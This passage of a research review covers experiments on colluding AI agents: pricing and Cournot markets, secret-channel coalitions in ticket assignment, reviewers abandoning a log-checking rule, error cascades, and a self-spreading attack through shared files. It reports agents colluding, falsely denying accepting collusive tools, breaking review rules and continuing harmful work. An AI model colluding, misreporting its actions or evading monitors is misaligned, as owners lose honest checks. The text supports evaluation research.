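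The wording of the offer also affected newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all accepted every neutral offer of a private channel. When the offer called the channel unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 0% and Claude Opus 5 100%. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offer if the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one described as unable to see the decision. A test that makes its purpose obvious could therefore miss an agent's willingness to accept such a channel.

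Asking the agents afterwards was no more reliable. When the observer could see only Claude Sonnet 5's own report, the model always denied having accepted a collusive tool. It also denied accepting some fair tools, so its false reports may not have been attempts to hide collusion. Evaluators should use the system's logs to record which permissions an agent accepted.

### Written prohibitions and fines

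If agents are willing to collude, an owner or regulator might forbid it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with fines in a Cournot market, where companies choose how much to produce and a larger total supply lowers the price. Two agents each ran a company that could make two products at different costs. They could not talk to each other, but they saw each other's past output and kept notes between rounds.

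The suspected collusion is market division, in which each company leaves one product to the other. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the companies specialised, and how much more one company dominated each product, than expected under competition. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs.

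| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The prohibition explicitly banned coordinating output and dividing the market but made little difference overall. With GPT-5 Mini, the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Under the sanctions, scores fell in all six model combinations. A program monitored the companies' output and could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a company from the market.

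Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $300 and the program sanctions it half the time, the expected loss from a sanction must be at least $600. But the program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so much of the improvement may have come from correcting behaviour after it began rather than deterring it.

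Another possible explanation is the advice in the sanction notices, which told agents in every round to "diversify across commodities". Diversifying directly lowers the collusion score, so agents could have lowered their scores by following the advice even if they ignored the fines. The written prohibition also forbade specialisation, which suggests that a general instruction isn't enough, but it gave no feedback during the run. A condition with the same notices and no fines would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't report one.

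The score also doesn't show whether customers benefited. Total profits fell by about 16% compared with the market without rules, but fines may account for part of the drop. Agents might also specialise because they favour the product that is cheaper for them to make, without any expectation about what the other company will do. Forcing a change in output, as Tran and Yu did with price cuts, would help distinguish that habit from a division of the market that both companies enforce.

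### Does the instruction to maximise profit explain the results?

In the market experiments, the experimenters tell agents to maximise profit and give them few other goals. Perhaps the agents collude because they have, in effect, been asked to.

The secret-tools study tested this most directly. Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival but kept the rules and scoring. All eight open-weight models responded as before. GPT-4.1 still accepted every private channel, but its acceptance of hints fell from 100% to 14%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100% to 68% for the channel and from 100% to 24% for hints. So the instruction strongly affects some models, but others accept an unfair advantage without it. The test doesn't fully answer the objection, because a scoring system still implies that players should try to win.

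A profit goal does not always lead to enforced collusion. Most of the untrained agents in Tran and Yu's markets had that goal and never punished a price cut, although the prompts in the main experiments included nothing about competition or collusion. Agents do not always cooperate either, and those with contradictory orders in Anthropic's conflict experiment sabotaged one another. But the executive's warning in the auction raised prices sharply, and Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in wording could substantially affect how far prices rose. Testing a model with a single prompt therefore can't establish how readily it colludes.

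Anthropic reports no control for its pricing game in which the agents lacked the profit goal, and the auction and Cournot studies kept that goal in every condition. The Cournot study added a prohibition, which tests whether a rule can override the goal but can't show what the agents would have done without the goal.

However, a profit goal is realistic for deployed pricing agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the central concern as high prices that arise without anyone designing the software to collude. A shop owner could cause this by asking an agent to increase profits. A bigger problem is that the experimental markets leave out conditions that deployed agents may face. An agent may have to keep customers loyal, follow company policies and get a manager's approval for large price changes. Its competitors may have different costs and use different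 software, which could make coordination harder.

A deployed agent may also have tools that make collusion easier to enforce, such as access to sales records that would reveal a competitor's price cut sooner. Tran and Yu did not test agents with such tools, and they warn against treating the lack of punishment in their experiments as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe.

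## Experiments on collusion in office and coding tasks

Companies want the agents in an office to coordinate, so collusion is harder to recognise there than between competing sellers. Two agents that privately settle who takes which job may be saving everyone time or keeping the best jobs for themselves. To tell the difference, an evaluator needs to know how well the whole team could have done.

### Assigning tickets as an optimisation problem

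Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, get this standard by writing the team's task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP. "Distributed" means that each agent makes part of the decision and knows only part of what matters. One of their tasks imitates a software team assigning tickets, the small jobs that make up a project. As a DCOP, it has five parts:

- the agents, A
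- the decisions to make, X, here one choice of ticket per agent
- the options for each decision, D, here any open ticket or none
- the scoring functions, F, each of which gives or deducts points for some combination of choices
- the ownership map, α, which records which agent controls each decision

The team's score for a complete set of choices x is the sum of all the scoring functions:

F(x) = Σ fₖ(x)

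The cooperative optimum, x*, is the set of choices with the highest score. Where nobody can be sure of finding it, Nakamura and colleagues instead use the result the same agents reach without collusion.

In the ticket task, the team earns points for every ticket an agent claims, with a bonus for urgent ones. It loses points for duplicate claims and for the work each ticket takes. The deduction for work depends on the effort the ticket needs and on the agent's skills and free hours. Each agent knows only the deductions for its own work, so the agents have to talk to find a good assignment. After the discussion, each agent claims one ticket or skips.

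### Regret and coalition advantage

Regret is the difference between the best available result and the actual one. Suppose agents A, B and C can choose among four tickets. An agent earns the points below if it alone claims a ticket, and agents that claim the same ticket earn nothing.

| Ticket | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the login page | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Improve the search | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Write tests | 6 | 6 | 5 |
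| Update the manual | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best assignment gives A the login page, B the tests and C the search, for a total of 9 + 6 + 7 = 22. But B would earn more from the login page. Over a secret channel, B and C agree that B will take the login page and C the search. C then falsely tells A on the public channel that the tests are already taken. A believes it and takes the manual, so the total drops to 2 + 8 + 7 = 17.

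The team's overall regret compares this outcome, x̃, with the optimum:

F(x*) − F(x̃) = 22 − 17 = 5

That is 23% of the best possible score. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its choices lower the team's score by at least Δ, so this coalition would count as Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 5.

An individual agent's regret shows how much more it could have earned if everyone else's choices had stayed the same:

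δᵢ(x̃) = max rᵢ(xᵢ, x̃₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x̃)

Here rᵢ is agent i's own points, x̃₋ᵢ is what the others chose, and the maximum is over everything agent i could have chosen. A could have earned 6 by writing the tests, so its regret is 6 − 2 = 4. B and C could not have done better by switching, so theirs is 0. Coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it:

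coalition advantage = 4/1 − (0 + 0)/2 = 4

A positive number means that the members got closer to their best available results than the other agents did.

This measure can miss collusion. If C had not lied, A would have written the tests, and the total would have been 6 + 8 + 7 = 21. A's regret would then be 0, because B already had the login page, and the coalition advantage would be 0 too. But B and C would have privately arranged to take A's best ticket. From the overall regret of 1, an evaluator could tell that there was a small loss but not who gained from it. Conversely, A might take the manual by mistake, which would give B and C an advantage without any collusion. The numbers therefore mean little until the evaluator compares them with those of the same team without a secret channel.

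### Adding a secret channel

Nakamura and colleagues compared three conditions using teams of six agents, two of which could form a coalition. In the first, the agents could communicate only through a shared public channel. In the second, two agents also had a secret channel, but their instructions stayed the same and no one suggested that they collude. In the third, the researchers also gave the two agents a hidden secondary goal, telling them that they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward.

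They describe an agent with a hidden goal as if it were maximising a mixture:

(1 − λ)F_n(x) + λF_c(x)

F_n is the score for the owner's goal, and F_c is the score for the coalition's hidden goal. λ ranges from 0, for an agent loyal to the team, to 1, for an agent that pursues only the hidden goal. It represents how strongly the prompts and messages push an agent towards the hidden goal, and is not set numerically. Pushing harder did not always help the coalition. With Kimi K2 Instruct, simply instructing agents to maximise the coalition's reward produced a larger advantage than prompts that also called for deception and manipulation.

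The original version of the study, from February 2026, compared six models on this task: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Kimi K2. A later version extended the comparison to 19 models, with ten pairs of runs for each.

Across those 19 models, adding the secret channel without new instructions changed agents' messages more clearly than their actions. A model judge rated the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 is compatible with no effect. Models whose messages became more suspicious did not reliably gain a larger advantage.

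Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the coalition had good plans but lost the tickets to other agents who chose before it. They used Kimi K2 Instruct and let the coalition choose first, but it still gained little. Its members passed over better tickets that were available when they chose.

### Scoring messages and actions separately

Comparing messages with actions gives four possible results, three of which Nakamura and colleagues name:

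| | Choices favour the coalition | Choices don't favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages suggest collusion | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| Messages don't suggest it | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini fell under direct collusion, both Kimi K2 models under attempted collusion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini under hidden collusion. These labels are based on ten runs per model, so they are more useful as examples of the categories than as conclusions about the models.

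The evidence for hidden collusion is the weakest. The researchers later extended GPT-4.1 mini's runs from ten pairs to 50 and found that the secret channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). But they had picked this model because its effect looked large in the first ten pairs, and the larger sample includes those runs. A fresh set of runs would be more convincing, though choices that favour two agents still wouldn't prove that the two had agreed on anything.

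The evidence for attempted collusion is also open to doubt. The task asks agents to coordinate, so two agents with a private channel will naturally use it to discuss tickets. On the judge's simplest scale, a rating of 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". A rise of half a point may therefore partly reflect ordinary planning in the private channel.

As in the auction experiment, an evaluator should score messages and actions separately. Messages can reveal a plan that failed this time but might work with better tools or a more capable model. Actions show whether the agents caused harm. A combined score would not distinguish a group that discussed collusion at length but did no harm from one that said little and did harm.

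Members' permissions also affect what a coalition can achieve. In another of the study's tasks, most agents ran hospital departments, and one, the provisioner, controlled a central stock of supplies. Coalitions that included the provisioner reliably achieved their hidden goals, whether to favour their own members or to damage the whole system. Coalitions of departments alone often failed, because they could do little except schedule patients badly. A test that left out the provisioner's powers would have made the same hidden goal look much less dangerous.

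Reading the secret channel also helped. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 when a monitoring model read their private messages and reported any coalition on the public channel. An owner can do this only if it knows the secret channel exists and has permission to read it.

### Ten tasks and a log that never arrives

The agents in the ticket task make one decision each, so they have no time to develop habits. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's work over ten episodes. An episode goes like this:

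1. Each agent does its own task, such as looking for a bug in a Python function, extracting records or searching a database. The program logs every tool call.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, each with at most 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only on the basis of the other agent's complete log, and otherwise to reject.
4. The program tells both agents whether their verdicts were right. Each writes a private note, which it keeps for later episodes.

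According to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, five messages can carry 1,000 characters, but the logs averaged 5,289. The complete log never arrived, so the rule always required the agents to reject.

The reward favoured breaking the rule. The pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the truth, whether or not the agent had seen the log. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same set-up and calculates the incentive. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In the paper's runs p was about 0.87, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points, while following the rule and rejecting earned 1.3. Agents that followed the rule therefore repeatedly received feedback that their verdicts were wrong.

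Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Across the ten models they tested, 66% of episodes were collusive, and 94% of sequences included at least one collusive episode. In 79% of sequences, collusion began by the sixth episode and lapsed at most once afterwards.

Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to this result. In the first, the agents openly agreed to accept each other's work because the log would not fit, which happened in 90% of trials with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the second, one agent accepted first and earned the reward, and the other then followed. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%. In the third, both agents separately decided to ignore the rule, without any agreement. This was most common with Claude Opus 4.6, at 68%.

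The agents' private notes record the change as it happens. In one run that Luo and colleagues quote, an agent wrote, after several of its rejections were contradicted, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Luo and colleagues also examined the runs that Shi and colleagues had released, and found that 98 of 100 agents built on Qwen3.6-27B wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a note, agents switched from rejecting to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The agents' writing therefore predicted their actions much better here than in Colosseum, perhaps because they were writing notes to themselves about a decision they would soon face again. A model judge labelled the notes, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy.

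In a control, Shi and colleagues changed the rewards so that agents earned points simply for accepting. Collusion with Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, Rzeczpospolita reports, although agents seeking only points should have accepted more often. The agents seem to have broken the rule when the reward seemed to be for accurate verdicts, but not when it seemed to be for accepting. Removing the agents' memory also ended the collusion.

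### Is this collusion or common sense?

A reader could defend the agents for accepting summaries. No one could meet their rule's condition for accepting work, the work was usually correct, and the feedback repeatedly marked rejections as mistakes. A human reviewer in that position might reasonably settle for a good summary. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, grants much of this and calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation". The changed-reward control also supports this defence because it suggests that the agents cared about being right.

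However, the agents could have obeyed the rule by rejecting, as new agents did when Cahyono removed the reward. He ran 15 pairs of each of three models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) for ten episodes with the same rule and message limit, and no pair ever accepted each other's work. When he changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries, the agents accepted almost every time. They evidently understood the difference between the two rules, and it was the reward that led them to treat the first like the second.

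The summaries were also useless to an owner as a check on the work, at least in the runs of Qwen3.6-27B that Luo and colleagues did themselves. Their percentages imply that the agents accepted 21 of the 26 faulty pieces of work they received (81%) and 124 of the 174 correct ones (71%). Under a sensible relaxation of the rule, the agents would still have accepted correct work more often than faulty work.

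The agents kept colluding after the reason for it was gone. Cahyono saved pairs that had accepted each other's work twice, then told them that rewards had stopped. GPT-6 Luna pairs still colluded in 56% of the following episodes, DeepSeek pairs in 100% and Gemini pairs in 97%. He regards this persistence, rather than the original adaptation, as the real problem. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair.

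"Collusion" may also be the wrong word, because two agents that receive the same feedback may each give up the rule without coordinating. Luo and colleagues provide a good test of this, because they paired an untrained Qwen3.6-27B with a version trained to keep the rule. Although its trained partner almost always rejected, the untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. With this model, most of what the study counts as collusion seems to be each agent breaking the rule on its own.

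Other models responded more to their partners. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one member of a colluding pair with a new agent, the remaining Gemini agent's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 56%. GPT-6 Luna's fell from 88% to 73%, while DeepSeek's barely changed. The new agents never accepted, so the old members did not spread collusion to them by example or by talking. When the reward continued, the new agents started accepting, and in two of the three models collusion returned more often than it developed between two new agents. For GPT-6 Luna, it returned in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for two new agents.

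These replacements are a partial version of the test for norms that the naming-game and lake experiments lacked. They suggest that the reward, more than any expectation between the agents, led newcomers to accept. "Collusion" fits the pairs that made an explicit deal, such as most of those built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but "parallel rule-breaking" would be more accurate for the pairs that never discussed one. The owner loses the review in both cases. Monitoring messages could catch a deal, but detecting two agents that had separately stopped checking would require examining their verdicts and the evidence behind them.

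### What the message limit did

The 200-character limit is a permission, since it determines what one agent can show another. Changing its size made little difference. In six-episode runs by Luo and colleagues, untrained pairs colluded in 40.0% of episodes with a limit of 100 characters, 43.3% with 200 and 51.7% with 400. All three limits are too short for a complete log, which seems to matter more than their exact size.

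Cahyono's most reliable remedy was to lift the limit. He told colluding pairs that they could now send complete logs, and he made one agent's work faulty. Over three episodes, the other agent accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. This is strong evidence that the agents could still review properly when complete logs were allowed.

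But agents do not always follow the rule once the limit is lifted. Luo and colleagues also ran untrained pairs that could send the whole log from the start. Allowing for differences in formatting, the complete log still failed to arrive in 37% of cases, and agents accepted the work in nearly all of them. Some may have received most of the log, which would make their acceptance less careless. The two results are compatible, because Cahyono announced the change and planted faulty work, while Luo and colleagues let agents use the longer messages as they liked. The limit therefore explains much of the rule-breaking in the original study, but agents also accepted work without the complete log when it could have been sent.

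In the auction experiment, an overseer shortened the sellers' messages to make collusion harder. Here, short messages helped cause the rule-breaking by cutting off the evidence that an honest reviewer needed. A deployed code reviewer often avoids this problem because it may be able to open the other agent's log in a shared repository without asking for it. The 94% figure is probably too pessimistic for that reviewer. It is more informative about a reviewer that must approve work it has no permission to inspect.

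## Experiments on how errors and opinions spread between agents

When every agent in a group makes the same mistake, one may have influenced the others, or the mistake may have a common cause, for instance because the agents are copies of one model. In the office experiments, many reviewers gave up their rule regardless of what their partner did. Closing the channels between agents can stop them from influencing each other, but it does not prevent a mistake that every copy makes on its own.

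### Copies that choose alike

In a writing workshop for agents, several agents across different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had given them a subject. Agents in separate runs had no contact, so they can't have copied the title from one another. The shared title is therefore cleaner evidence of a common origin than the branch name that 18 of 30 agents chose in Anthropic's game-building test.

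Adding reviewers helps less when they share a common origin. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, all three miss the bug in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases. If they are copies that always miss the same bugs, the figure stays at 20%. Deployed agents probably fall in between. Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

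Agents can also agree because they read the same misleading document. An evaluator who compares agents working alone with agents working together therefore has to give both groups the same files. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that the cause of shared behaviour can be unclear in real incidents too. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack all came to use one unauthorised message board. They could have learned of it through an unnoticed channel, learned of it from something in their tasks, or found it independently.

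### A lying scout and a lone witness

Anthropic tested how easily a false report influences an agent. In each episode, the agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted "scouts" each report part of the truth, and their reports overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decisions. Nobody warns the agent that a source might be unreliable, but eventually a lie contradicts an honest report.

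Anthropic measured how much of the accuracy gap each model closed between a trusting policy that believes every report and an oracle that knows which scout lies. For example, if the trusting policy were right 60% of the time and the oracle 90%, a model that was right 75% of the time would close half the gap. Newer models closed more of the gap. In the routing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

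Another Anthropic experiment tested the opposite skill, listening to a colleague who disagrees with everyone else. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held private facts that together favoured the better one. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and human groups often fail it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

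Across 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they didn't share the facts or didn't give them enough weight. If all four agents had voted by coin toss, the better option would have won at least three votes 31% of the time. Some models did worse than that, which suggests that the facts the agents had in common misled them.

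Making agents more sceptical could improve their results with the scouts but worsen them in the group discussions, and making them more trusting would do the opposite. For example, an agent that learned to ignore any source that disagrees with two others would soon ignore the lying scout. In a hiring discussion, though, it would also ignore the only colleague who knows that the favourite candidate was dismissed for fraud.

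A better rule would treat a report that others contradict differently from one they can't confirm. The liar's reports conflict with what other scouts saw, but nobody in the hiring group has evidence against the dismissal. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so an agent can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Permissions also matter, because an agent that could open the candidate's file would not have to decide whom to trust.

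### Majorities and experts

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 15 ways groups of agents can fail, from price-fixing to deadlocked negotiations. The ICML machine-learning conference accepted the study in 2026 under the title *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Huang and colleagues report using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may behave differently.

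In one experiment, ten agents judged a false news story about a revolutionary battery. The scientists behind the battery had withdrawn their paper because they could not reliably reproduce key data. Seven agents searched popular outlets, which promoted the story, and three checked specialist sources, where they were more likely to find the withdrawal. After each of five rounds of discussion, a summary agent gave a verdict. Its final verdict was wrong in six of ten runs.

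Huang and colleagues' detailed records mostly don't support their suggestion that the summary agent conformed to a mistaken majority. In four of the six runs with a wrong verdict, more agents had correctly called the story fake than had called it true. A simple vote would have done better than the summary agent, with six runs right, three wrong and one tied. In one wrong verdict, the summary agent cited "ongoing public and media interest", so the story's popularity may have misled it more than the number of agents that believed it.

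A debate about an overheating phone provides better evidence of conformity. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow down the processor. Engineers who had found a software bug wanted to release a patch, which was the right solution. A moderator heard both sides and decided. The researchers varied which side had seven agents and which had three, as well as which solution the moderator preferred at the start.

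| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Slow the processor | 2 of 4 |
| Analysts | Release the patch | 4 of 4 |
| Engineers | Slow the processor | 1 of 4 |
| Engineers | Release the patch | 0 of 4 |

The moderator made the wrong decision in six of eight runs when analysts were in the majority, but in only one of eight when engineers were. It switched sides in seven of eight runs when the majority opposed its initial preference. The majority seems to have influenced the moderator, because the moderator and the options stayed the same while the group changed. However, a larger side also makes more arguments, so the moderator may have responded to those rather than to the number of agents. The researchers could have tested this by comparing seven agents repeating one argument with one agent making it.

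### Deferring to a senior doctor

The most striking result comes from a chain of five agents that planned a patient's treatment:

1. The first agent added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. The second recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines called for.
3. The third played a biased senior doctor and recommended a worse treatment.
4. The fourth checked for allergies and dosing errors.
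5. The fifth wrote the final plan.

In ten runs, the last two agents were told nothing about the doctor's status, and the final plan always followed the guidelines. In ten others, their prompts emphasised the doctor's experience but also warned that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan always repeated the doctor's mistake.

Only the description of the doctor changed between the two conditions, so this is strong evidence of deference in this chain. It is less clear whether the mistake reached the final plan because the fifth agent deferred directly to the doctor or because it relied on the fourth agent's approval. Giving the description to the fourth agent alone would show whether its approval was enough for the mistake to reach the final plan. This matters for deployed groups because an owner may add a review step believing it provides an independent check.

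### Errors passed down a line

In a chain, later agents often see only what the previous agent wrote. Huang and colleagues studied such a chain, in which three agents turned a technical report into an advertisement. An engineer summarised the report, a designer wrote the advertisement from the summary, and a product manager polished it without seeing the report. A model judge scored the advertisements from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated), and the average scores for the five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3.

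For one phone, the original report advised against use at the beach or in a pool. The engineer kept a version of this warning, but the designer left it out and advertised the phone to "adventure seekers". The product manager was not allowed to read the report, so it could not have restored the warning. Across all the advertisements, omissions and exaggerations made up 56 of the 61 errors. Copywriters exaggerate even when they work alone, so a single agent with the full report should have written advertisements for comparison. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the distortion came from the chain.

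In another test, a travel-planning group received requests that needed clarification, such as a trip to "Springfield", the name of several American cities. GPT-4o by itself asked which one the user meant. In the group, a planner chose a Springfield and passed the itinerary to booking agents. Another user wanted to see the Colossus of Apollo in Rhode Island. The ancient statue stood on the Greek island of Rhodes, but the planner invented a related visit and a booking agent confirmed it. Across the study's four ambiguous requests, two for travel and two for share trading, the agent that received the request never asked for clarification.

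Huang and colleagues conclude that joining a group makes a model less likely to ask questions. But the planner was the first agent in the chain, so no other agent had influenced it when it failed to ask. Its assigned job of producing an itinerary may by itself explain the failure. A single agent with the same job description would be a better comparison than GPT-4o without one. The booking agent's confirmation is clearer evidence that an error can pass from one agent to the next.

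### When agents leave their roles

Some failures that look collective involve little or no influence between agents. In a simulated warehouse, one agent was supposed to fetch items and another to pack them. Agents earned 10 points for each completed operation and lost 0.1 points for each second they waited. The packer worked faster and often had nothing to do. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took over some of the fetching in nine of ten runs, while with GPT-4o mini it never left its role. The agents could not message each other, and neither the software nor their instructions prohibited switching roles. The packer was responding to the penalty and to what it could see of the other agent's progress.

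In another experiment, a manager divided a market report for a coffee shop among three workers, who wrote their sections without seeing one another's. A model judge rated how much the workers duplicated one another's effort, from 1 to 10. For a task that needed only two workers, the average rating was 4.3 when the workers saw only the manager's assignments and 7.0 when they could also read the customer's request. For the clearest task, the average was 2.7 either way. Since the workers couldn't see one another's sections, the duplication came from their assignments and the request they shared. Each condition had only three runs, but the result suggests that letting agents read more can make them behave more alike.

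### Warnings and mediators

The warning that authorities can be wrong prevented no mistakes in the treatment experiment. Other instructions helped only partly. When five agents shared a computer, telling them to put its capacity limit ahead of their own tasks reduced overuse but didn't end it. In a project where every step needed a volunteer, telling the agents that the project would fail if a step went unclaimed reduced failures from three of six runs to one of six. When one or two steps were much less rewarding, five of six runs failed even with this instruction.

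Changing an agent's role in the discussion worked better. Three agents representing different cultural communities had to plan a festival, and a fourth summarised their positions after each round. In three runs with a neutral summariser, only one group reached the researchers' threshold for agreement, and only occasionally. When the summariser also proposed compromises, all three groups reached the threshold. But the summariser also scored the agreement, so it was grading the success of its own proposals.

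These tests support the claim that instructions are often too weak. The conference abstract makes the stronger claim that existing safeguards for individual agents can't prevent such failures. The tests don't establish this, because they mostly varied prompts and roles. For example, they did not test whether a final agent with permission to look up the guidelines would still defer to the senior doctor.

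### When does a cascade grow?

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. For a cascade of errors, it is the average number of other agents that each affected agent affects:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of peers that an affected agent reaches, and p is the probability that each of them adopts the error. Suppose an agent posts a false claim in a channel that five others read, and each has a 0.3 chance of adopting it and posting it to five new agents. R is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the first agent leads to an average of 1.5 newly affected agents, then 2.25, then about 3.4 in successive rounds, and the cascade grows. If each agent reaches only three peers, R is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the cascade shrinks.

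Write permissions largely determine k. An agent that can post only in a folder that three others can read reaches at most three agents through it. If it can post to a channel with 29 other members, the cascade can grow if each member's chance of adopting the claim is above about 1/29, or 3.4%. If a test gives agents narrower write permissions than they would have in deployment, a cascade can therefore shrink in the test even though the same model and the same error would make it grow in deployment.

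Even in a shrinking cascade with R at 0.9, one false claim affects an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, agents before it dies out, including the agent that started it. A growing cascade can also stop early by chance. If each agent has five peers and each peer has a 0.3 chance of adopting the claim, there is a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance that nobody adopts the original claim. About 32% of such cascades eventually die out, so a single run in which an error doesn't spread is weak evidence that it can't.

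These calculations assume that every affected agent reaches the same number of unaffected peers and that each peer decides independently with the same probability. They also assume that the group is large and that affected agents don't correct themselves before passing the error on. Groups of agents can violate all of these assumptions:

- **Copies decide alike.** If five copies always make the same decision, all five adopt the claim 30% of the time and none does 70% of the time. R is still 1.5, but most cascades stop immediately, and the rest start with five new agents.
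- **Agents follow majorities.** De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent's choice depends on how many others already hold an opinion. An error might rarely spread from one agent but become hard to resist once half the group believes it.
- **Files remain after a conversation ends.** The empty contact list in the AI Village kept misleading agents that found it later, so k can keep rising long after the original mistake.

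An evaluator could estimate R directly by planting one harmless false claim in one agent and counting how many agents adopt it from that agent, then from each agent that adopted it. The logs must record what each agent read, because two agents with the same false belief may have got it from different sources or invented it separately.

### Spread through shared files and hidden connections

Wu and colleagues measured reach and adoption separately. To study adoption, they inserted a record of unsafe work in progress into an agent's history and told the agent to continue, using 20 scenarios and four model set-ups. The agents carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of those with the inserted record. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to cause harm after the record than after a direct request for the same harmful result. Agents may therefore readily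 continue harmful work that they would rarely start themselves.

A message from a peer is probably less persuasive than these records, because the agents received the records as work already under way rather than as a colleague's suggestion. If it were as persuasive, an agent would need to reach only two or three others for a cascade to grow. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether affected agents would pass the behaviour on, and they acknowledge that they did not observe a self-sustaining cascade.

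To study reach, the researchers examined public software for testing agents. One common set-up ran agents in isolated software environments (containers) but left them on the same network by default. The researchers sent three test messages from one container to another. Turning off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer, and so did using a different system that gave each project its own network. Because the researchers supplied the address themselves, the test shows that the containers were connected, but not that agents would find the connection. An evaluator who assumed that k was zero because the agents had separate tasks could have been wrong.

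*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures R directly, though for a deliberate attack rather than an ordinary error. The attack is text designed to spread through files that agents share. In simulated groups of 30 agents, each agent affected early on affected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. R fell below 1 as unaffected agents ran out. A few agents and files did most of the spreading, so an average can hide the accounts whose write permissions matter most. Agents often kept the attacker's goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on, so a search for the original text would miss some of the spread.

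Removing one communication channel may not stop agents from passing on misaligned goals. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which system prompts gave agents misaligned goals. When the researchers disabled the agents' memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

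## Laboratory tests on shared computers and code repositories

Agents that share a computer can delete each other's files, stop each other's programs or close each other's accounts, while agents that can only talk have to influence each other through persuasion. In August and September 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published tests in which groups of agents used real tools on shared systems inside closed environments. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents sabotaged one another. In DeepMind's, about a quarter of the agents objected when others cheated, but they had no power to stop it.

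### Three agents with contradictory orders

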